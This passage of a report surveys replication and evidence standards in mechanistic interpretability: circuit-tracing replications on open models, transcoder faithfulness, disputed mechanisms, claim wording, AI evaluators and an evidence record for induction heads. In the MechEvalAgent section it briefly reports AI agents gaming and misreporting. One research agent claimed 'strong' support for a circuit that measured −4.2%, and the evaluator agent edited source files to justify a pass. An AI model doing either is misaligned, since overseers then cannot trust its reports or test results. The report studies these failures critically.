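The most influential features favoured large numbers, as the 2023 study would predict. But feature 425104 promotes much the same numbers whatever the starting year, so it doesn't compare anything. This works well for 1711, but for 1790, 30 of the 39 numbers above 60 would be wrong. A feature that computes "later than 11" and one that always promotes large numbers look the same on the original prompt, so distinguishing them requires testing other starting years.

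Other features were so narrow that they resembled lookup-table entries, and two of those listed in the table seem wrong for the task. Feature 402486 favours small numbers, and the other follows a rule that an odd year should lead to an even one, which has nothing to do with how long wars last. The neurons in the 2023 study depended on the starting year more consistently.

Selecting features over many prompts, as the 2023 study did, would make the comparison fairer, and Goodfire suggests it might remove some of the distracting features. The new study shows that the method finds relevant features without the laborious experiments of the earlier work, but can divide a known circuit into quite different pieces. A reader who had seen only the new graph would probably describe GPT-2 as using a collection of rough rules, whereas the earlier study described it as making a comparison.

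### The same case study with ordinary neurons

Transcoders might divide a computation in misleading ways, so a good test is to repeat an analysis without them. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, January 2026) did this for the Dallas example, using the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

Ameisen and colleagues found that neurons performed much worse than transcoder features in their graphs. Arora and colleagues measured the neurons at a different point inside the MLP layer and used a better method of calculating influence. With these changes, about 200 neurons were enough to explain a model's behaviour almost completely on a test of subject-verb agreement. That made neuron circuits about as compact as circuits of sparse autoencoder features, though Arora and colleagues did not make the same comparison with cross-layer transcoders.

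For the Dallas prompt, their program selected 257 influential neurons. The researchers chose 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions, which fell into six groups matching Anthropic's: capital, state, Dallas, Texas, "say a capital" and "say Austin". Changing a group's activations altered the model's top answer as expected for every group except "state". When they suppressed the Texas neurons, for example, the model named the capital of another state.

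The match is less striking because the researchers knew which six groups they were looking for and kept only 9% of the neurons. But a program had written the descriptions in an earlier project, so nobody could have worded them to fit. The interventions are stronger evidence. The researchers also tested one "say a capital" neuron on all 50 questions in their dataset, whereas most attribution graphs explain a single prompt. Changing the neuron's activation switched the top answer from the capital to the state for most of the questions.

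In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) found a reason for the agreement. Across 13 open transcoders, many features were near-copies of single neurons, and in late layers these often made up about half of all feature activity. They also searched Gemma 3 4B for features that track the position in a line of text, like those Anthropic had reported in Haiku. They found eight clear examples, seven of which followed the behaviour of a single neuron.

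### What a result on another model says about Haiku

Analyses of two open models, using two kinds of units and separately written software, now support the Texas step. The original finding is therefore unlikely to be an accident of Anthropic's code. Haiku may still answer the question differently, and the only direct evidence about Haiku comes from Anthropic's own interventions.

Anthropic's claim that Haiku plans its rhymes is a harder case. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Haiku seemed to choose "rabbit" before writing the second line, and then to build that line towards it. Hanna and Ameisen tested five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They counted a model as planning only if an internal representation both caused the later word and shaped the words leading up to it.

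Hanna and Ameisen changed the rhyme features at the end of the first line and let the models write the second. The larger models switched to the new rhyme in about 40% of cases, a respectable rate given that the best model normally rhymed only about 60% of the time. But the rest of the line did not seem to prepare for the new rhyme. The models were just as likely to produce the new rhyme after the original wording as after the wording they had written during the intervention. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that these models choose a rhyme in advance but do little to build the line around it.

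The failure in Qwen does not refute the claim about Haiku, a much more capable model. On a simpler task, choosing "an" before "accountant", only the 14-billion-parameter model among the five succeeded consistently, so the ability seems to grow with size. A success in Qwen would also have been weak evidence for the claim, because a small model is a poor test of what a large one does.

Comparing models of different sizes is also harder because each model needs its own transcoders. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026), another study of Qwen-3, notes that apparent differences between models could come from differences in transcoder quality. It found that the copy of the smallest model gave the same next token as the original 98.7% of the time, and treats this as ruling out the problem. That result is reassuring about the outputs, but a copy can produce the same output as the original through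 different internal steps.

A finding about Gemma applies to Haiku only if the two models work alike, but a fault in transcoders could affect any study that relies on them. If transcoders represent a smooth method of addition as a lookup table in open models, they may have done the same in Haiku, where Anthropic also reported lookup-table features. Researchers can therefore use open models to judge how far to trust the Haiku graphs, but not to confirm any particular graph.

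### Shared software and shared assumptions

The replications differ in how much they share with the original work.

| Work | Model | Units in the graph | Software that built the graph | Authors in common with *Circuit Tracing* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hanna and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B | Transcoder features | circuit-tracer | Lindsey and Ameisen |
| Hanna and Ameisen | Qwen-3, five sizes | Transcoder features | circuit-tracer | Ameisen |
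| Goodfire | GPT-2 Small | Transcoder features | Its own | None |
| Arora and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Neurons | Their own | None |

A bug in circuit-tracer could affect every graph it produces, just as the bug in Anthropic's linear-algebra library affected every score in the 2021 diagram. This kind of error is easy to test for. Circuit-tracer and EleutherAI's Attribute both calculate connections exactly, so they should agree almost perfectly when given the same prompt, model and transcoder. A feature's incoming connections should also add up to its activation before the threshold.

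Separately written programs can all work correctly and still draw the wrong circuit if they share the false assumption that a transcoder uses the same mechanism as the model. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, presented at ICML 2026, used a toy model whose real circuit was known. The transcoder could replace a chain of several steps with a sum of single steps that gave the same answers, and common sparsity penalties encouraged it to do so. The Transformer Circuits Thread describes a related problem in networks that compute absolute values, where a transcoder can match the network's outputs but use a different mechanism.

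This bias tends to remove intermediate steps, so it is unlikely to have created the Texas step. But it could have created or exaggerated the shortcut from Dallas to Austin.

Shared transcoders can also make results look more stable than they are, because everyone who downloads the same transcoder gets the same features. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders on one layer of Gemma 3 4B, changing only the random starting values within each pair. In the largest pair, each transcoder had about a million features, but only about 22,000 had a close match in the other. These accounted for 14% of feature activity. Two laboratories that each trained their own transcoder could therefore trace the same prompt and get graphs made mostly of different features.

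The researchers set a strict standard for a match, and many more features recurred in another type of transcoder. A supernode may also be more stable than its members, since different sets of features could together represent Texas. But rerunning a graph with the same downloaded transcoder can't test this. A better replication would train a second transcoder, and libraries such as *CLT-Forge* (2026) are making that more practical.

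### The tools in late 2026

Developers have dealt with some of the early limits. In *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*, Lin, Chanin and Hanna (April 2026) announced graphs for Qwen3-1.7B that include attention. These graphs can show why the model attended to one token rather than another, which the "Aunt Sally" graph could not. Neuronpedia also now lists a community tool for repeating interpretability papers on other models. Users of circuit-tracer can now trace the difference between two possible answers to investigate why a model ranked one above the other, according to the release notes from Decode Research, which has taken over the tool.

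Other researchers are trying to automate the labelling and grouping. *ADAG* (2026), by the same four researchers as the neuron study, uses a language model to describe each group based on what influences it and what it promotes. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) presents a pipeline that always gives the same result for the same input and takes 14 to 24 minutes per example on a single GPU. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends the method to a model that also processes images, but still relies on human experts to produce the final circuit.

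The largest gap is in the models that the tools can handle. Hanna and Ameisen found that a lack of public transcoders held back work on large models. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested transcoders for models with up to 27 billion parameters. These models use every neuron for every token, but most leading open models send each token to a few of many specialised groups of neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski advise against using transcoders for models of this second kind, because they have so many neurons that a sufficiently large transcoder would be impractical.

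## What evidence an interpretability claim needs

Public tools let outsiders examine a model and its features, but people with access can still disagree about a mechanism. Researchers have disagreed about the mechanism in networks so small that anyone could train one and test it on every possible input.

### Two accounts of how a network combines shuffles

The networks had learned a group operation. A group is a set of reversible operations in which doing any two in turn has the same effect as a single operation in the set. The 120 ways to shuffle five cards are an example. Given two shuffles, the network has to output the single shuffle with the same effect. There are only 14,400 possible pairs.

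Bilal Chughtai, Lawrence Chan and Neel Nanda argued in 2023 that the networks represent each shuffle as a matrix, multiply the two matrices and compare the product with every candidate answer. In 2024 Dashiell Stander and colleagues concluded instead that neurons sort shuffles into families called cosets, such as all those that move the top card to third place. If the first shuffle moves the top card to third place and the second moves the third card to the bottom, together they move the top card to the bottom. That rules out 96 of the 120 possible answers, and a few more tests of this kind leave only one.

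These are the two contradictory peer-reviewed studies mentioned near the start of the report. A simplified case shows why the networks' answers alone could not settle the matter. Let *P*<sub>a</sub> be the 5 × 5 matrix that rearranges the cards as shuffle *a* does. For shuffle *b* followed by shuffle *a*, the matrix account gives candidate *c* the score on the left:

$$\mathrm{tr}\big(P_a P_b P_c^{-1}\big) = \#\{\text{cards that } c \text{ puts in the same place as } b \text{ followed by } a\}$$

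The right-hand side is the number of coset tests that *c* passes, with one test for each card. Multiplying matrices and counting matches give every candidate the same score on every input. The real networks use more complicated matrices, but the difficulty is the same.

In 2025 Wilson Wu and colleagues found structure in the weights that neither paper had described and that accounted for parts of both explanations. They tested their own explanation by turning it into a mathematical proof that a network's accuracy is at least a certain value, using less computation than running every input. Such a proof must assume the worst case for anything left unexplained, so an explanation with a large gap guarantees very little. Their explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for some, but fewer than half, of the networks they trained, and they could not get a useful guarantee from either earlier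 account. Their reconciliation of the two accounts is therefore well supported but incomplete.

### When several circuits fit the same behaviour

A mechanism is non-identifiable if the available evidence fits several explanations equally well. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality Is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, point out that circuit experiments usually establish existence and that researchers then describe the result as if it were unique. If *S* is a set of components that produces a behaviour, the experiment supports the statement on the left, but calling *S* "the circuit" implies the one on the right:

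$$\exists\, S \qquad \text{versus} \qquad \exists!\, S$$

An existence claim means that at least one such set exists, and a uniqueness claim means that exactly one does. Evidence for the first doesn't establish the second, and more data of the same kind won't change that. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a hypothetical translation model trained on text in which every doctor is male and every man is a doctor. A neuron that makes the model choose the masculine "el doctor" could represent either "doctor" or "male". A million more sentences from the same source would fit both readings, but a few sentences about male nurses could distinguish them.

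Non-identifiability matters when researchers want to predict what a model will do on unfamiliar inputs, because explanations that predict the same behavior on the tested prompts may predict different behavior on new ones. Someone who only wants to make the model more polite can ignore the problem and use any component that has that effect.

The score that a circuit receives also depends on how researchers test it. To see whether a circuit is enough to produce a behaviour, they ablate everything outside it. A common measure of success, called faithfulness, is

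$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{F(C)-F(\varnothing)}{F(M)-F(\varnothing)}$$

where *F*(*M*) is the whole model's performance, *F*(*C*) its performance with only the circuit intact, and *F*(∅) its performance with everything ablated. In 2024 Joseph Miller, Bilal Chughtai and William Saunders found that such scores are highly sensitive to apparently minor choices about the ablation. They concluded that the choice of ablation partly determines what task the circuit has to perform. Suppose a model has to complete "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". If researchers replace the other components' outputs with averages over similar prompts, those averages still contain the information that a name comes next, and the circuit only has to pick the right one. If they use zeros, the circuit has to supply both pieces of information. A faithfulness of 90% therefore means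 little until the reader knows which ablation produced it.

Even several kinds of evidence together can fall short of supporting a claim. *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) studied attention heads in three language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. In one of them, Qwen, ablating five selected heads damaged clock-time arithmetic much more than other tasks. A simple classifier could read information about the task from the selected heads, and restoring the leading head's activation at the prompt positions repaired 82% of the damage. Many researchers would conclude from these results that the head selects the operation.

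Quirke then moved the head's activation from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt. If the head carried "add", the model should have moved towards the answer to the addition. The log-probability of that answer rose by 1.209, but it rose by 1.338 when the activation came from a prompt that required the same operation as the target. The transfer had moved general context from one prompt to another. Without the control, the first increase would have looked like evidence that the head carried "add". The full test covered only about 8 of 15 combinations of model and task, so other heads may still carry operations in a form that transfers.

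### How researchers word their claims

The wording of a claim matters if experiments often support less than its obvious reading. Joshi and colleagues compared the obvious reading with what the experiments supported for 186 claims from 50 papers, using a three-step scale from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The lowest step covers correlations, the middle step covers the average effect of an intervention, and the highest covers counterfactuals, which concern what would have happened on one particular input if some part of the network had been different. They also put claims of necessity and uniqueness on the highest step.

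In 53.5% of the claims, the wording could suggest a higher step than the method reached. Typically, researchers patched activations, which is an intervention, and then wrote that certain heads "perform" a task or make up "the circuit". In 12.4% of the claims, the gap was two steps, for example when researchers train a classifier on activations and write that the model "encodes" a concept.

These percentages are uncertain. Claude Opus 4.5 did the main coding, and people wrote the definitions and oversaw a check of 43 claims against the original papers. Seven AI models then coded all the claims again from a fixed prompt, and the share they rated as overstated ranged from 34% to 66% across models. The coders also ignored hedges, so they treated "may encode" like "encodes". Leaving out gaps that came only from the word "the" or from conventional verbs reduces the main figure to 47%.

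Joshi and colleagues use "encodes", one of the most important words, inconsistently. Their coding guide puts it on the highest step, but their checklist for other researchers gives "X encodes Y" as an example of the lowest. This inconsistency supports their argument that the field lacks agreed terms. They stress that the study doesn't show the findings to be unreliable, and one of their examples of overstated wording came from a paper whose results several groups had replicated.

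For a smaller audit in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Zezheng Lin and Fengming Liu (2026) picked ten papers to represent four types of method and checked whether each stated the assumptions that connect its experiments to its causal claims. In activation patching, for example, one assumption is that the patch doesn't switch on a parallel pathway that the model doesn't normally use. None of the ten papers had a section devoted to such assumptions, although six discussed them in part. Five treated a performance score, such as faithfulness, as support for a causal claim without saying what else had to be true. Only two clearly distinguished the score from the assumptions, and both were critiques of existing methods.

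A single person coded the ten papers, and some of the judgements are questionable. Lin and Liu attribute to GPT-2 the features that Bricken and colleagues found in a one-layer transformer. They also record no test that could have counted against that paper's assumptions, although it included a baseline with shuffled weights. An extension to 30 papers again reports no dedicated sections, but the coders saw only abstracts and basic details such as title and venue, which cannot show what sections a paper contains. The ten-paper result is still plausible, since few authors in this field would think of writing such a section. It indicates that the convention is missing but doesn't estimate how many claims are wrong.

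### An evaluator that runs the code

Both audits examined what researchers wrote. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) built MechEvalAgent, an AI evaluator that also runs the code. They tested it on 30 research outputs in mechanistic interpretability. Ten were repositories by human researchers, ten were an AI agent's attempts to repeat known results, such as the circuit that compares years, and ten were an agent's work on open questions, such as how a model recognises sarcasm.

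MechEvalAgent, which is based on Claude Code, answers yes-or-no questions under three headings:

- **Coherence.** Do the conclusions match the recorded results, and did the researchers justify their choices and report uncertainty?
- **Reproducibility.** Does the code run and compute what the description promises? Can a fresh session of the same AI model, without access to the report, get results within 5% of the original?
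- **Generalisability.** Does the finding hold for at least one new model and one new input?

Three of the paper's authors independently answered the same questions, each for a share of the projects. MechEvalAgent found at least one reproducibility failure in more than 90% of the projects and a coherence failure in 80%. The human judges recorded 87 failures, of which the agent found 67. It also reported 51 failures that the judges had not recorded. Its answers matched theirs on more than 80% of the questions.

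Some of MechEvalAgent's findings would have been very hard to get from a paper. In one project, a research agent reported a correlation of 0.66 between a circuit's outputs and the full model's, but MechEvalAgent got 0.72. The results differed because the original code used only the first 20 examples, which was not disclosed. In another project, the research agent concluded that its results "strongly" supported a known circuit for choosing between names, but the circuit's measured performance was −4.2% of the full model's. Among the human-written repositories, one lacked the code for two published experiments, and another contained a notebook file too damaged to open.

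People caught problems that the agent missed. For example, a neuron's effect of +0.13 was reported as an average over all tasks but came from a single translation task. People took 2.2 hours per project on average, and 3.35 hours for human-written repositories. The agent usually took under half an hour for the AI-generated projects and about an hour for the others.

When Bai and colleagues took away the agent's access to the code, or let it read the code without running it, its agreement with the human judges fell to about 45% on average. This supports publishing code with interpretability claims, though part of the drop results from the test's design. An agent that cannot run code has no good way to judge whether the code runs, and the restricted agents tended to answer "fail".

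The 90% figure needs similar care. The agent assessed each project three times, and a single failed run out of three counted as a failure. Suppose that a sound project has a 5% chance of failing each of the ten standard reproducibility questions. The chance of at least one failure is

$$1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 40\% \qquad \text{or} \qquad 1 - 0.95^{30} \approx 79\%$$

where the first figure applies if the three runs always agree and the second if they are independent. Some of the failures also have little to do with whether a result is right. One question asks whether a block of code repeats another, and the agent and the judges agreed on it in only 30 to 40% of cases. Another asks whether every block runs, although research agents often hit an error early on and fix it in the next block.

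The 51 extra issues are also uncertain because only one judge assessed each project, so nobody knows how many of the issues a second person would have found or rejected. The judges gave the agent's assessments more than 4.7 out of 5, but they had helped to build the system. Bai and colleagues also saw the agent edit source files to justify a pass, though stricter instructions and file restrictions mostly stopped this. The individual examples are better evidence than the totals because anyone with the repositories can check each one.

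### Repeating a claim with new code

MechEvalAgent starts from the researchers' own repository, so most of what it does is re-execution. *Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to replication. In its August 2026 test, AI systems received only the central claim of each of 16 recent interpretability papers and had to design and run experiments without access to the paper or its code.

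Three human experts scored the results. Mechanist, the team's own system, got 83.3% for experimental design and 92.2% for carrying out the experiments. It did better than plain Claude Code and much better than an earlier system called AI Scientist. The scores rate how well each system did the work, not how many claims held up. A careful replication that contradicted the original paper could score highly if it explained the difference plausibly.

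An AI replicator may also have learned the answer beforehand, because well-known interpretability results appear in many models' training data. Bai and colleagues suspect that this is why their research agent declared strong support for the circuit that scored −4.2%. Withholding the paper doesn't help if the model has memorized it. A better test would mix true claims with altered versions, such as the right behaviour attributed to the wrong head, and check whether the system rejects the false ones.

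Organised human replication avoids some of these problems. Lan and colleagues mention Second Look Research, which aims to produce open-source replications of interpretability and AI safety work in one central place. An organisation that exists to replicate other people's work has less reason to leave out failed replications than authors who choose which replications to print beside their own article.

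Deciding which claims deserve this effort still seems to require human judgment. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton asked AI models to choose the better of two safety research proposals in 92 pairs. The best model agreed with the experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. With so few pairs, 60% is barely distinguishable from guessing. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November with newer models, two scored near chance and one below it. A model that judges proposals badly could still be good at checking finished results, but it would be unwise to let current models decide which experiments would best test a claim.

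### Proposed standards and continuous review

Several groups have proposed standards that overlap considerably. Lee and colleagues want claims to be falsifiable, reproducible and able to predict a model's behaviour. Lin and Liu ask authors to say in the abstract whether a claim is causal, list the assumptions behind it, test at least one and explain what would follow if it failed. In their checklist, Joshi and colleagues also ask which rival explanations remain and where the claim stops applying. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, proposes a framework with five dimensions and includes notebooks that reproduce key findings.

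Lan and colleagues focus more on what happens after publication. They observe that much of the useful checking happens in forum comments, chat servers and social media posts, where newcomers won't find it and it may disappear. For example, a researcher commenting on a forum post retested the name-choosing circuit with a stricter method and recovered only fractions of the original effect. Lan and colleagues propose a public platform where people could attach such results, including failures and unfinished work, to the specific claim or plot they concern. The community would turn recurring lessons into guidelines. The platform would also record which assumptions each claim depends on and notify the claim's followers if one proved false.

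They illustrate the guidelines with an invented audit of a medical model. Researchers claim that certain components help the model recognise a possible heart attack, because patching them raises the probability of the label "urgent". The auditors can reproduce the plots. They then calculate a different measure,

$$\Delta \ell = z_{\text{urgent}} - z_{\text{non-urgent}}$$

where *z* is the model's raw score for each label, and find that several of the components make little difference or even reduce it. The probability of "urgent" can rise just because unrelated words became less likely, without any change in the model's preference between the two labels. Running the authors' code again would never have revealed this.

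Lan and colleagues answer five objections to guidelines. The first is that practical success is enough, so nobody needs a guideline if an intervention steers a model well. They reply convincingly that somebody still has to define "well" and test it in realistic conditions. Two more objections are that standards would stifle new ideas and would be too hard to define. They answer that guidelines should be minimal and shouldn't impose one threshold on every case. The last two are that the field is too young and changes too quickly. They argue for starting with drafts that anyone can revise, and point out that general methods such as activation patching have lasted. This only partly answers the objections, because a guideline for patching doesn't cover how to compare two transcoders.

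Getting people to take part is a harder problem, and Lan and colleagues list it among their limitations. Distill's commenters on adversarial examples spent weeks on their work, but they knew the journal would publish it. Lan and colleagues suggest giving reviewers public profiles that record their replications and corrections, which would help only if employers and universities valued those records. Lan and colleagues have not yet tested the platform with users.

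Checklists also encourage superficial compliance. Lin and Liu acknowledge that authors might paste in standard paragraphs about assumptions, and want reviewers to reject those that don't specify what would count as disproof. Lan and colleagues warn that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour. A short record of specific results is harder to fake than a general statement of good practice, because each entry contains something a reader can check.

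### An evidence record for induction heads

The table below shows what such a record could look like for the narrow claim that induction heads find an earlier copy of the current token and predict the token that followed it. The evidence comes from the studies described at the start of the report and from the correction to the 2021 article.

The last three columns mark what each format can supply. "Shows" means readers can see a result the authors obtained, and "tests" means they can produce a new one. The marks apply to a notebook that still runs on a public model, and a hosted tool that displays attention patterns and allows ablation.

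| Entry | Evidence for the claim | Interactive article | Notebook | Hosted tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | On repeated random tokens, the head attends mostly to the token after the earlier copy. Scores near chance would count against the claim | Shows | Shows | No |
| Random data | The top heads in eight small open models score between 0.869 and 0.978 | Shows | Tests | Tests |
| Held-out data | An outside researcher found likely induction heads in GPT-2 and GPT-Neo using the published definition | Shows | Tests | Tests, on the models it offers |
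| Null baseline | A random head would score about 0.011. To add: the highest score in untrained networks of the same size | Shows | Tests | Only if it hosts an untrained network |
| Intervention | Ablating all induction heads reduced two models to chance on a synthetic task; ablating as many random heads had little effect | Shows | Tests | Tests |
| Rival explanations | Attending to any likely next word: random tokens exclude this. Matching several earlier tokens: partly supported | Shows | Tests | Tests, with new text |
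| Code | Public for the induction scores of Yin and Steinhardt; no announced release of the 2021 model's weights or the library with the bug | Links to it | Supplies it | Usually hides it |
| Failures | The simplest version of the claim explained only 35% of the loss in one test; a bug hid one head's role in a published diagram | If the authors report them | If the authors report them | No |

The baseline entry specifies the highest score in an untrained network because researchers pick the highest-scoring heads in the trained one. Among several hundred heads, the highest score can be well above the typical score by chance, so a typical random head is too easy a comparison. This probably makes no difference for scores near 0.9, but it could determine whether a score of 0.1 is better than chance.

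The scores, the ablations and the 35% come from different models, but a reader might wrongly assume they all describe the same heads. A stricter record would name one head in one public model and fill in every row for that head. A notebook suits this well because one file can calculate the score, ablate the head and run the untrained networks for comparison.

Whatever the format, authors have to write down their failures. If an interactive article lets readers explore fifty heads but doesn't mention that its hypothesis explained only a third of the loss when tested, readers are unlikely to discover this by clicking. A notebook may preserve an abandoned analysis by accident, but authors usually tidy their notebooks before publishing. Later researchers also need somewhere to add their own failures.

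In a similar record for the broad claim that induction heads account for most in-context learning, the first row would have been harder to fill in, because it would have needed separate predictions for Olsson and colleagues' own measure and for few-shot tasks. The few-shot prediction would have had no evidence listed beside it until somebody ran the ablations.
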